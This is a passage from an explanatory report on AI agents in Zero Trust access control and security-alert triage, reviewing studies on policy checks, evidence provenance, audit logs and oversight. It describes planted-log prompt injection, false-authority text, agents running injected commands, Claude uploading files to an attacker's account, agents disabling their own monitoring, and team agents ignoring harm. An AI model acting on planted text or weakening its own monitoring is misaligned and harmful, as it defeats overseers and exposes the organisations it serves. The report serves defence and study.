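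| Data-access policy (supporting) | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Device health (supporting) | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 3.45 | 2.97 |

T is 2.97 / 3.45, or 0.86, so the laptop gets access despite the alarm. The device-health agent may have recommended denial, but the algorithm ignores denial recommendations from supporting agents. With the same trust score of 0.2, the agent would have needed a confidence of about 0.66 or more to block the request.

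Adding agents makes the problem worse. Suppose all eight specialists take part, and seven report a trust score of 1.0 with a confidence of 0.95. If the eighth, a supporting agent, reports a trust score of 0 with complete confidence, the strongest alarm it can raise, T is still 0.87.

The outcome for the suspicious program on the finance laptop would therefore depend on which agent noticed it. The threat agent could veto the request, but the same finding from the security-events agent would only lower an average. Google's system in 2016 could restrict a laptop because of a single infection report. An organisation could get similar protection by refusing any request that any agent scores below a minimum, but it would also refuse more legitimate requests when an agent was wrong.

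The weights are another weak point, because each agent reports its own confidence. Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, compared two models' confidence with the share of people who had made the same choice. They found a moderate correlation for GPT-4o (0.51) and essentially none for GPT-4.1. They calculated confidence from the probabilities the models assigned to their answers, because earlier research suggested that these are more reliable than a model's own evaluation, which is what Agentic-ZTA uses.

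Roy and colleagues also report inconsistent confidence figures for one of their demonstrations. The main text lists 0.60 for the identity agent and 0.85 for the certificate agent, while the appendix lists 80 and 75 out of 100. The figures may come from different runs. If so, the weights changed considerably for the same request.

### A test that plain rules won

Roy and colleagues tested the system on 160 synthetic requests. Half were compliant, with valid certificates, healthy devices and the right security clearance. The other half had problems such as failed identity checks, outdated patches or several sessions open at once.

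Agentic-ZTA made the right decision on 95.0% of the requests. It admitted three of the 80 hostile ones and refused five of the 80 legitimate ones. Its precision, the share of refusals that were correct, was 93.9%, and its recall, the share of hostile requests it refused, was 96.3%.

The rows of the published results table add up to 78 hostile and 82 legitimate requests instead of 80 of each. This is probably a copying error, because swapping two of the entries, 75 and 77, corrects the totals and reproduces the reported precision and recall. The number of wrong decisions is eight either way. The small size of the test creates more uncertainty. With only 80 hostile requests, the true share that the system would admit could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. An attacker may also be able to try repeatedly until one request succeeds.

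Each of the five wrong refusals could affect more than the refused request. The system revokes a device's certificate when it refuses a request, so a legitimate user could lose access to other resources as well.

The researchers also wrote the same policies as if-then rules, which made no errors on the same 160 requests. The rules took 0.7 milliseconds on one request used to compare speed. Agentic-ZTA took about 46 seconds on that request, which a core agent vetoed, and 134 seconds on a different request that went through both groups of agents.

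An employee might tolerate a two-minute wait once a day, but a Zero Trust network makes these decisions constantly. When Roy and colleagues sent many requests at once, the system never completed more than 0.61 a minute. At that rate, re-checking six open sessions every ten minutes would leave no capacity for new requests. A graphics processor would normally speed up a language model considerably, but the test computer had none, and the researchers have not measured how much one would help. They accept that the prototype is too slow for real-time enforcement.

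### Whether agents adapt better than rules

Roy and colleagues argue that agents are still worth having because they can respond to new threats, adapt faster to policy changes, explain their decisions and work without an administrator writing every rule. Responding to new threats would be the most valuable of these. A rule covers only the situations its author thought of, and an agent might recognise a dangerous request even if it breaks no rule.

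The test does not measure whether the agents can catch attacks that the rules miss, because the rules caught every hostile request. The rules' perfect score shows that the policies fit the dataset, but it is little evidence of how they would cope with a real attacker. A better test would remove the rule for one kind of attack and check whether the agents still refused it. It would also have to count how many unusual but harmless requests they refused, since a system that rejects everything unfamiliar would catch new attacks too.

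The argument about policy changes is weaker. Agentic-ZTA's agents look up the current policies each time, so an administrator can change a policy without retraining the model. But somebody still has to write the new policy, and rule engines can look up current policies too. *Say What You Mean* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such engine, the open-source Open Policy Agent, which keeps policies separate from the applications they govern. For one demonstration, Roy and colleagues wrote the policies as machine-readable conditions, each marked "allow" or "deny", which a rule engine could use almost unchanged.

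Looking up policies also introduces a new kind of error, because an agent cannot apply a rule it fails to retrieve. In a small test with seven queries and seven rules, the search ranked the correct rule first six times and second once. A company with thousands of rules would have many more near-matches that could fill the five places.

The explanations are useful to an operator only if they are correct. In the same demonstration, a drone used a certificate that was already active in another session. The gateway detected this and attached warnings about a duplicate certificate and suspected cloning, and the first rule in the policy set covered this situation. The identity agent denied the request, but the certificate agent allowed it, partly because it judged one existing session and one new session to be acceptable. An operator who read only that explanation might have found it reasonable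 and agreed.

### Eight agents, one model

Roy and colleagues claim that a compromised agent could at worst block legitimate access and never admit an intruder by itself. The vetoes give some support to this claim. In the cloned-certificate demonstration, the identity agent stopped a request that the certificate agent had approved.

Still, a single compromised agent could change the decision. Suppose three honest agents each report a trust score of 0.8 with a confidence of 0.9. None of them vetoes the request, but the combined score T is 0.8, below the 0.85 threshold. A fourth agent under an attacker's control could report 1.0 for both trust and confidence, which would raise T to just over 0.85 and admit the intruder. A compromised policy engine agent would be even more dangerous, since it decides which agents to run and carries out the final decision.

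The claim also assumes that the agents fail independently. All of them run on a single copy of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and receive much of the same information about each request. They differ only in their instructions, tools and policy collections. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of evidence, several agents may make the same mistake, and a prompt injection that works on one may work on the others. The study included no prompt injection attacks. The two agents' disagreement over the cloned certificate shows that different instructions can produce different answers, but one case cannot show how often the agents would fail together.

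Roy and colleagues compare their design to separation of duties, the practice of splitting a sensitive task so that no one can complete it alone. A company that requires two signatures on a large payment expects the second signer to use their own judgement. The company could get something similar from software by giving the agents different underlying models or by making one of the checks an ordinary rule.

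### Other tests of models against written policies

Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, reports what looks like the opposite result, with a language model easily beating rules at controlling access in a homework system. The system had seven policies, one of which allowed grading only after at least two reviews. Mistral 7B, a small open model, was right 98.5% of the time after training on examples of these policies. The best of three traditional systems was right 58.5% of the time, and one that relied on users' roles was right 14.5% of the time, much worse than guessing.

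These were weak baselines because they could not properly use facts such as the number of reviews. Zisad used a program to calculate the correct answers from the seven policies, so a rule engine that applied those policies in full would have scored 100%.

A more serious problem is that the test apparently could not distinguish a model that had learned the policies properly from one that used a very crude shortcut. The detailed results are consistent with a test set of 200 requests in which only the uploads and three requests to replace homework deserved approval. A rule that allowed every upload and refused everything else would then have been right 197 times, or 98.5%. Its precision, recall and F1 score (which combines precision and recall), averaged over approvals and refusals, would also match the published figures exactly. The sample decisions in the paper follow the same pattern, with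 one approved upload and six refusals of other kinds of request.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025) designed a more demanding test in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*. They took two public collections of questions about databases and created four roles with different permissions for each database. A program worked out which questions each role was allowed to ask, and the language models had to answer those and refuse the rest.

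Longer policies made the models less reliable. On the harder collection, one GPT model's F1 score for refusals fell from 0.81 with short policies to 0.63 with long ones. Using a second model to check the database query before it ran usually helped, but its score also fell, from 0.90 to 0.69. By contrast, the program that supplied the correct answers could apply even the longest policy exactly. The decline is discouraging for organisations that hope to use AI because their access policies have become too long and complicated to manage.

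Llama 3.1, the model behind Agentic-ZTA, has also had mixed results elsewhere. In *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025), a small version of it made between 75% and 97% of access decisions correctly, depending on the data and how the system was set up. On the data where it scored 75%, ModernBERT, a much smaller model that the study used to classify requests, scored 92%.

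The models in these tests are all at least a generation old, and current ones would probably make fewer mistakes. But if an organisation has written down exactly what it allows, a model can at best match a rule engine's accuracy. The model would also be slower, as Zisad acknowledges.

### Decisions without a written rule

A language model is more useful where nobody has written an exact rule. Groschupp and colleagues studied one such case, phone apps' requests to use the camera, contacts or location. They collected 14,682 decisions from 307 people and gave the same requests to six language models. The models agreed with the majority of people on 75% to 86% of the requests, depending on the model.

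Agreement with the majority is a poor measure of security because people often approve too much, so the researchers included six requests that were clearly unnecessary for what the user was doing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all six. Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three, fewer than the four that most users refused. Some models approved a request when it came with a plausible reason, such as a booking app needing the user's location for location-based services. The researchers assumed that no app was trying to deceive the model, but a company could not assume this about an intruder.

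They also tested a version of GPT-4o that had read each person's description of their privacy preferences. When it disagreed with a person's choice, they showed the person its decision and explanation, and 49% of the responses then favoured the model. The model may have raised something the person had overlooked, but the researchers note that they could not tell whether its explanations were correct or merely persuasive.

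One of their experiments suggests a safer way to use such a model. They let it approve a request only when its confidence was 100%, let it refuse at 50% or more, and left the rest to the user. The model then decided 64% of the cases and never approved anything the user had refused. However, 30% of its decisions were refusals of requests the user would have allowed. That many wrong refusals might be acceptable for access to a phone's microphone, but in a company, where each one could stop someone's work, staff would soon ask for exceptions. The method also needs a model with meaningful confidence scores, and GPT-4.1's were nearly always high.

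### Using the model to write the rules

Another approach is to have a language model help write the policies and let an ordinary rule engine make the decisions. Cheng and colleagues tried both jobs in a smart-home system. The user describes a policy in plain language, such as letting children watch television only between 6 and 8 p.m. at weekends. A model turns this into a structured rule, and the system checks that the rule matches the description and does not conflict with other rules.

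Cheng and colleagues report that all the rules were correct after these checks. The best model was only 88% accurate when deciding individual requests. Their system therefore passes the model's decision to Open Policy Agent, which checks it against the stored rules before it takes effect.

Other researchers have also had good results with writing rules. *LMN* (2025) describes a tool that converts written policies into rules a computer can enforce, with precision and recall close to 100%. *Towards Harnessing the Power of LLMs for ABAC Policy Mining* (2025) tests whether Gemini and ChatGPT can infer the rules from a record of who has access to what. It uses artificial data because, according to the paper, researchers have few public datasets of real access decisions. Agentic-ZTA and LLMAC also had to use invented requests because of this shortage.

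A model that writes rules can still get them wrong. Cheng and colleagues describe how an unclear interface or a developer's misreading could cause a similar error. A parent wants a smart lock to keep guests out after 10 p.m., but the rule blocks them only until midnight, so the lock would let a guest in at 2 a.m. It would make the same mistake every night, but the parent could find the wrong time by reading the rule and fix all later decisions by correcting it once.

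## Checks between an AI's verdict and its enforcement

In the finance laptop example, the triage agent concludes that an unfamiliar program is probably hostile and proposes isolating the laptop and revoking the employee's credentials. Before the request takes effect, the company can check which agent sent it, whether that agent is allowed to take this action now, whether an attacker could have written the evidence, and whether the conclusion is correct.

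Checks on identity and permission establish who may act, but they don't test whether the judgement behind an action is right. Suppose the hostile program's author has planted text in it describing the program as a routine update. The agent accepts the description and closes the alert. It passes both checks because its identity is genuine and it is allowed to close alerts, but the intruder stays on the laptop. Anthropic likewise warns that traditional access controls will not stop agents from misusing legitimate permissions.

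| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent's credentials and signed evidence about its software | A confirmed identity or a refusal | A genuine agent that planted text has misled |
| Permission | The proposed action, its target, the state of the alert and the policy | Allow, review or deny | A wrong action that the policy permits |
| Evidence | Each log entry and its origin | A label for how much of the entry an attacker could control | Genuine evidence that the agent misreads |
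| Conclusion | The verdict, with records or opinions from other sources | Agreement or a reason to investigate | Errors that the sources share |

### Which agent is acting

An agent with a cryptographic identity holds a private key, and a certificate from the company links the matching public key to the agent's name. When the triage agent contacts the system that controls laptops, the system sends it a random number. The agent signs the number with its private key, and the system checks the signature with the public key. An impostor without the private key cannot produce a valid signature, and replaying an earlier one fails because the number is different each time.

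This proves that the sender holds the key, but an attacker may have copied the key or altered the agent's software. Attestation provides evidence about the software itself. *Zero Trust for AI Systems* (2026), a proposed security architecture, defines an attestation as a cryptographically signed statement. In a typical design, a protected chip in the server records a fingerprint of the agent's software when the software starts, then signs the fingerprint. The laptop-control system compares this fingerprint with that of the approved version.

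Short-lived credentials limit what a thief can do with a stolen token. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends issuing a separate token for each step in a chain of calls. If the triage agent asks a second agent to isolate the laptop, the second agent receives a token for that call alone instead of a copy of the first agent's token. OpenAI says that stopping an agent may leave its existing tokens valid, and that revoking its credentials may not stop work already under way. A team that suspects a problem with its triage agent therefore has to stop the agent and revoke its credentials.

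A system also has to check whose credential accompanies a request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a weakness that an outside researcher reported in Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. A malicious file contained hidden instructions and an access key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because it went to Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs to work. Anthropic changed the filter so it accepts only the token issued for the current session.

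Ordinary attestation describes the software that started, so it cannot show whether an agent was later misled by something it read. In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) tried to address this for AI agents on high-performance computing systems, the large shared machines that scientists use. Their system, AEGIS, attests to an agent's behaviour by comparing it with a profile of the files, network destinations and tools the agent's task requires, with limits on how much data the agent may move. A monitor in the operating system records what the agent does and sends a signed report every second to a central verifier, which checks it against the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to files, suspend its job, or end the job and revoke its credentials.

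Li and colleagues tested four kinds of attack, including hidden instructions in shared data and two compromised agents that cooperated to move data out. AEGIS detected all four in each of three trials, with a median delay of about half a second. Most of that delay arose because the test launched each attack halfway through a one-second reporting interval. Before detection, the agents had sent a median of between 50 and 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is very little scientific data but enough to contain a password.

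AEGIS also raised no alerts on 42 harmless actions, but with so few actions, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 7%. When the researchers turned off any one of four specialised detection mechanisms in a controlled version of the test, AEGIS missed only the attack that mechanism was meant to catch. An attack that none of the four is designed to catch might therefore go undetected unless it breaks one of the profile's general limits.

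A system like AEGIS could detect the triage agent trying to open payroll files or contact an unknown server. But an agent that wrongly closes an alert uses its normal tools on its normal data, so its behaviour would match its profile. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and they recommend human review of profiles where security matters most.

### Whether the action is allowed now

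To isolate a laptop, a language model must request a tool, and separate software carries out the request. A policy check can run between the request and the action. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call this a move from access control to action control, because the check also covers which tools an agent uses and what it does with them at the moment it acts.

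*Agentao* (2026), a design for running agents under a policy, has a typical check. It takes the tool, the details of the request, the current state of the system and the policy, and returns one of three answers: allow, ask a person, or deny. For the triage agent, the policy might be:

- **Allow** isolating an employee laptop that an open alert names.
- **Review** any request to revoke the credentials of someone who can approve payments.
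- **Deny** isolating a server, or a second machine under the same alert.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) states the conditions for approval as a formula, with only two possible answers. If *p* stands for the permissions that apply to a request, *r* for the requirements and *f* for the prohibitions, then:

allow ⇔ (p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ (¬f₁ ∧ ¬f₂ ∧ …) ∧ no error

LEANGUARD allows a request only if at least one permission applies, the request meets every requirement, no prohibition applies, and the software evaluates the policy without an error. For example, if the alert database is offline and the software cannot tell whether a laptop has an open alert, it refuses the request. LEANGUARD comes with a computer-checked proof that it never returns "allow" for a request that breaks the formal policy. This guarantee depends on accurate facts about the system and on every consequential tool call going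 through the check. It covers what the agent does, not how the model reasons.

The details of a request matter as much as the tool it uses. *MetaPermit* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has to pay a refund. The system allows a transfer to the customer's account but blocks one to an account that an attacker chose, although both use the same tool. It uses a language model to judge whether the details fit the user's goal, so that part of the check can be wrong. In the laptop example, ordinary code can make this check by comparing the machine in the request with the one in the alert.

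Some rules depend on earlier actions. *Sapien* (2026) describes a policy engine that tracks completed tool calls, so a company could require the agent to retrieve the endpoint software's record before it isolates anything. When Sapien blocks a request, it returns the condition that failed. This helps an agent correct a mistake, but it could also help a manipulated agent find a request that will pass.

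*NOMOS* (2026) takes its facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the model's own claims. An agent therefore cannot get approval by asserting that a manager has agreed. The check takes microseconds. The paper also compares NOMOS with a design in which a language model reads the whole conversation before each action that changes something. In 250 simulated airline-service conversations, that design needed 347 extra model calls and lengthened the simulations by 74% on average.

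In security work, a tool result may contain text that an attacker wrote. If a rule treats an approval note in a support ticket as fact, anyone who can edit the ticket can satisfy the rule. The policy check should take its facts from systems the attacker is unlikely to control, such as the company's inventory of machines.

A policy can also be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) warns that a rule engine's consistency does not prove that its rules are correct or complete. NOMOS similarly notes that a check that exercises no judgement will enforce a faulty rule exactly as written. ToolGuardian recommends testing whether each rule ever takes effect, altering rules to see whether the tests detect the change, and having other people write some of the test cases.

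The policy gap most likely to matter in triage is the lack of checks on an agent's decision to do nothing. A company may write careful rules for isolating laptops and revoking credentials but let the agent close alerts freely. An agent misled by planted text could then close a real alert without any policy check. Closing an alert should count as an action, with its own conditions for sensitive machines.

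### Hard and soft boundaries

All of these policy checks run outside the model that proposes the action. Resilient Cyber distinguishes hard boundaries, which code outside the AI enforces and the AI cannot override, from soft boundaries, which hold only if the AI follows its instructions. "Never isolate a server" is a soft boundary when it appears in the triage agent's prompt and a hard one when the isolation tool rejects every request that names a server.

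A model receives both its instructions and its evidence as text and may confuse the two, so text planted in the evidence can weaken a rule that exists only in the prompt. The isolation tool receives a machine's name and checks it against a list without interpreting the log entries, so planted text does not change the list.

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how well models obey one soft boundary, an instruction to report findings without making fixes. Eight models investigated faults in cloud systems using logs that contained planted commands. When the models had permission to fix problems, they tried to run the planted command exactly as written in anywhere from 0% of trials (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 86.2% (Llama 3.3 70B). When they were told only to report, the rate was 1.9% or less for seven models but still 30% for Llama. An agent with no tool for running commands could not have run one in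 any trial.

A model can recognise an attack and still take a dangerous action. Claude Opus 4.6 detected the planted instructions in 128 of 160 trials but attempted a dangerous command in 25. Some of those attempts may have been unrelated to the attack, since the model also attempted dangerous commands in 9 of 50 trials with harmless logs.

Soft boundaries can also fail without an attacker. ABC News reported two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

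Users can also give an AI agent harmful instructions without realising it. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code routine-looking instructions, one of which sent login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that safeguards in the model had nothing unusual to detect, because the request came from the user. The defences that would have worked were a block on the outgoing connection and a limit on which files the agent could read.

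Resilient Cyber counts human approval steps as soft boundaries, but whether they are soft depends on how a company builds them. An approval step is soft if it is only an instruction in the triage agent's prompt to ask before revoking credentials, which the agent can ignore. The agent cannot skip the step if the identity system rejects any request without a person's signed approval, although the person may still approve a mistake.

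Hard boundaries can also contain errors. Anthropic reports that the network filter it wrote itself failed in the Cowork case, while the widely used isolation software in its products worked. Even a perfect hard boundary only limits the damage, because it cannot detect whether the program on the laptop is hostile.

### Whether the evidence can be trusted

Attackers often write part of the security logs used as evidence against them. Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, point out that an attacker can do this without an account. A public web server records the addresses that visitors request and the usernames they try. The same request can carry both an attack and a message to any AI that later reads the log.

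The evidence check should therefore record where each item came from and who could have influenced its content. For the finance laptop, it might produce the following:

| Evidence | Who determines the content | What the agent can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| The program's name and description | The program's author | Finding other copies, but not concluding that the program is harmless |
| A fingerprint of the file | The endpoint software, which calculates it | Comparing the file with known programs |
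| A comment in a support ticket | Anyone who can edit the ticket | Deciding whom to ask |
| A record of connections at the network gateway | The gateway | Checking the laptop's own account of its connections |

A digital signature on a log entry can prove that the endpoint software recorded the entry and that nobody has changed it since. But if the entry contains the program's description of itself, the signature proves only that the software copied the description accurately. An intruder with full control of the laptop may also be able to tamper with the endpoint software, which makes the gateway's separate record more valuable.

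Summaries have to keep the labels. Anthropic warns about systems in which one agent reads untrusted material and passes a report to another. If the second agent trusts the report more than the original material because another agent wrote it, it will also give too much trust to any planted text the report repeats. A summary should carry the same warning as the least trustworthy item it draws on. The same applies to an agent's stored memory, which can bring planted text back in later sessions.

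### Planted text against AI triage

Pandey and Bhujang tested how often planted text changes an AI's verdict. They generated artificial logs, planted one of four kinds of text in the 120 malicious entries in each test, and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model. The model classified entries, summarised them or recommended a response. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of text, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest of three simple defences.

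These averages understate the risk because an attacker can choose the most effective method. Plain orders to ignore previous instructions never changed a classification, but false claims of authority, such as text that appeared to come from a security administrator, made the model label 68% of malicious entries harmless. Telling the model to treat log fields as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. Limiting the model to a fixed set of answers, the defence with the best overall average, reduced it only to 33%, because the false text could still influence which answer the model chose.

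Summaries were even more vulnerable. Text that imitated the structure of the log succeeded in 96% of undefended cases and in 38% under the strongest defence. The model usually omitted the attack or played it down rather than explicitly calling it harmless, so a monitor that looked only for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

*StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026) tested newer models on choosing the correct severity for an alert and compared their verdicts on clean and poisoned versions of the same cases. Its "attack success" figure counts every wrong answer on a poisoned case, even if the model also got the clean version wrong. The paired comparison is more informative because it counts only cases where the model was right on the clean version and wrong on the poisoned one.

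| Model | All wrong answers on poisoned cases, no defence | Right when clean, wrong when poisoned: no defence | The same, with text filtering only | The same, with StateFence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 21.9% | 29.7% | 4.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 34.4% | 18.8% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3% | 25.0% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 25.0% | 31.3% | 6.3% |

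Planted text made roughly a fifth to a quarter of the verdicts wrong. More than half of Claude's and Grok's wrong verdicts had another cause, since both models also misjudged cases without planted text. Blocking every injection would still have left a company with an unreliable triage agent.

Filtering out suspicious text made the results worse for all four models. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares suggest that it removed context the models needed while leaving the verdict unprotected. They found a similar problem when models extracted indicators of compromise, such as hostile web addresses, which help a team find the same intruder elsewhere. A filter designed for summaries cut the share of indicators the models recovered to between 51% and 75%, while one designed to preserve indicators kept it at 93% or more. On the finance laptop, a filter could likewise remove suspicious log text that the analysts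 need.

Ready-made filters have the opposite weakness, because they can miss attacks planted in logs. In Shah's test, the three that examined the logs each caught at most one of 32 attacks, although they recognised the same text outside a log.

StateFence gets most of its improvement from written rules that can override the model's answer. For instance, evidence that someone has misused a privileged account makes the alert critical whatever the model decided. These rules did well without any filtering. But the researchers wrote them by hand for scenarios like those in the test, including suspicious commands on a finance computer, so the results partly measure how well the rules fit the cases. One rule can lower a correct verdict of "critical" to "high". The published figures for Qwen with StateFence are also slightly inconsistent, because the paired failures exceed the total number of wrong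 answers, apparently by one case out of 64.

In tests with GPT-5.4 on more realistic public data, the paired failure rate was 4.7% with StateFence and between 12.5% and 17.2% with three existing defences. The researchers tried only 12 cases of text written to get around the known rules, so an attacker who studies a company's rules could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

### Whether the conclusion is right

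An agent can misread even genuine evidence, so the company needs a way to test the agent's verdict. The most direct way is to look for evidence that should exist if the verdict is true. If the program on the laptop is a harmless update, the company's software-distribution system should have a record of sending it, and other laptops should have received it too. If the program is stealing data, the network gateway may show connections to an unfamiliar address. Neither record depends on information the program provides about itself.

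A second source helps only if it is independent of the first. StateFence blocks certain high-risk actions unless the agent cites at least two sources, but an attacker may be able to write to both. Dai and Guerra-Manzanares included such attacks, which spread the planted text over several entries that each looked harmless. A sound rule would require at least one source that the attacker is unlikely to control.

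#### A second model

A second model can also review the verdict. As with the agents in Agentic-ZTA, this helps only if the two models make different mistakes. If each misses 10% of intrusions and their errors are independent, both will miss only 1%, but if they always fail together, both will miss 10%. A company has to measure how often the models miss the same intrusions to know which figure is closer.

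One such reviewer is an Anthropic model that checks Claude Code's commands before they run. Anthropic reports that it blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic describes it as one layer to use inside a sandbox, not a replacement for one. These figures cover proposed actions, so they do not show how well a second model would judge malware verdicts.

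Having agents criticise one another's work is less reliable than it sounds. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same model. In one task, the agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but doing both was impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by a team of nine than for software built by one agent.

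The researchers tried several forms of review, including some with instructions to look specifically for safety problems, but none reliably solved the problem. The most effective remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any agent's work, and to have the coordinating agent write down the safety requirements.

Much of the problem was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did. When they noticed harm, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job. In the sepsis task, differences in testing, discovering and trying to fix problems accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents.

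The size of the effect varied greatly, and in a second task, building a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview was only three points. The study used only Claude models and included no security work, so it cannot show how well a second opinion would work in a SOC. Still, it gives a company reason to doubt that adding reviewers is enough. In a triage team where one agent reads logs, another examines the file and a third writes the summary, each agent could do its part well without anyone checking whether the final verdict makes sense.

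#### Explanations

An explanation can help an analyst find an error, but it answers a different question from whether the verdict is true. SHAP, a common method for explaining the scores of machine-learning models, divides a score among the features that produced it. It starts from the model's average score. It then estimates how much each feature raises or lowers the score, averaging over the different orders in which one could add the features. The contributions add up to the final score:

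score = average score + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Suppose the endpoint software's malware model gives the average program a score of 0.10 and the program on the finance laptop 0.90. SHAP might attribute 0.35 of the difference to the lack of a publisher's signature, 0.25 to the folder the program runs from and 0.20 to its contact with a new web address. An analyst would then know which features raised the score. But a payroll tool that a colleague wrote last week could have all three features, and it would get the same score and explanation even though it isn't malware.

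The explanation is still useful for finding bad reasons. If the program's own description had lowered the score by 0.40, the analyst would know that the model was relying on something the attacker controls.

A language model usually explains its answer in prose, but the explanation may not describe what actually produced the answer. Pandey and Bhujang recommend requiring the model to cite the specific log fields that support any verdict of "harmless". Software can then confirm that the fields exist and check whether an attacker could have written them, but deciding whether they justify the verdict still takes judgement.

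#### Trials and audits

A company can also test the agent before giving it any power to act. During the test, the agent judges live alerts, and the system records its verdicts without carrying them out. Analysts handle the same alerts as usual, preferably without seeing those verdicts. The company then compares the agent's verdicts with the analysts' and investigates the disagreements.

Such a trial can quickly reveal how many harmless programs the agent would have blocked. Missed intrusions are harder to measure because real intrusions are rare. To be 95% confident that an agent misses fewer than 1% of intrusions, a company would need to see it catch about 300 in a row. Few companies have that many, so most would have to add simulated attacks, including some with planted text. The result would then depend on how closely the simulated attacks resembled real ones.

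Once the agent is working, auditors can investigate a sample of its decisions, but a small random sample will probably miss rare mistakes. If the agent closes 10,000 alerts and ten of them are real intrusions, a random sample of 200 has about an 18% chance of including any of the ten. Auditors will find more if they also select the riskiest cases, such as closed alerts on finance machines or verdicts that depended on text an attacker could have written. They should still include some random cases, because the agent may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Audits, like approval steps, also depend on how well people judge the cases.

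### What the decision log preserves

An audit depends on a record that neither the agent nor an intruder can quietly change. Li and colleagues use a hash chain for this. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different one. The fingerprint stored with each log entry covers both that entry and the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

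Here eᵢ is the new entry, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. If someone later changes the entry that closed the laptop alert, its fingerprint and all later ones no longer match.

The chain makes tampering evident but does not prevent it. An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint, or delete the most recent entries, so the company needs to keep copies of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder cannot reach. The chain also cannot recover events the system never recorded or correct entries that were false from the start.

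What auditors can reconstruct depends on what the company logs. OpenAI's minimum record includes the person or system that started the task, the agent's identity, the relevant context and policy, the action and its target, any approvals, and the result. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a longer chain that runs from the original data through retrieval, inference, recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. For the finance laptop, a good log would let an auditor answer these questions:

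- Which copy of the triage agent handled the alert, and which version of the model did it use?
- Which log entries did it read, and who could have written them?
- What did it conclude, and which evidence did it cite?
- Which policy rule allowed or blocked each request?
- Did a person approve anything?
- When did the laptop lose its connection, and did the system also end the employee's open sessions?

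*Zero-Trust for Agents* (Bouzoukas, 2025) also proposes storing enough information to replay an incident and reverse its effects. A language model may give a different answer to the same input, so a replay can show that the planted text can mislead the model, but not prove that it did so during the incident.

Many logs record only the action. Anthropic notes that when planted text steers an agent into stealing data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request. An auditor who has only the agent's name, the time and the words "alert closed" would see a normal decision on the finance laptop. To find the cause, the auditor also needs the text the agent read. OpenAI advises companies to limit how much of this content they keep, because it may include private information. One compromise is to store a reference to the text in each log entry and protect the original separately, provided the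 company keeps the original long enough to investigate.

Keeping the text also creates a risk that other AI agents will read it. After the exercise in which Claude Code sent out an employee's credentials, Anthropic staff posted the successful instructions in an internal chat to discuss them. Someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read the chat, so the staff added a distinctive marker to the conversation that would help them notice if any agent picked up the instructions.

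## Which security decisions are left to people

Staff can use a detailed log to find out why the triage agent cut a finance employee's laptop off the network, but by then the employee may have lost a morning's work. A company therefore has to decide in advance which actions the agent may take alone. In this case, the agent might close the alert, isolate the machine, revoke the employee's credentials, wipe the disk or notify customers of a breach. These actions differ in how easily staff can reverse them, from isolating a laptop, which they can reconnect in minutes, to notifying customers, which they cannot undo.

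### Forms of oversight

People can oversee an automated decision in four ways:

- Approval before: the software proposes an action and waits for a person to agree. This is a human in the loop.
- Supervision with power to stop: the software acts without waiting, while a person watches and can halt or reverse the action. This is a human on the loop.
- Notice after: the software acts and then tells a person what it did and why.
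- Periodic audit: people examine a batch of past decisions, perhaps once a month, and correct the system if they find a pattern of mistakes.

Supervision and notice are easy to confuse because both let the action go ahead, but supervision needs someone on duty who is ready to intervene. If the analyst is asleep when the message arrives, the company has only notice, even if its policy uses the word "supervision". Isolating a laptop takes seconds, so even an attentive supervisor can rarely stop it, and the power to reverse it matters more than the power to intervene.

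ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The agencies recommend combining live monitoring and interruption during a task, mandatory approval for some decisions, and audits and reversal afterwards.

### Reversibility, blast radius, time and confidence

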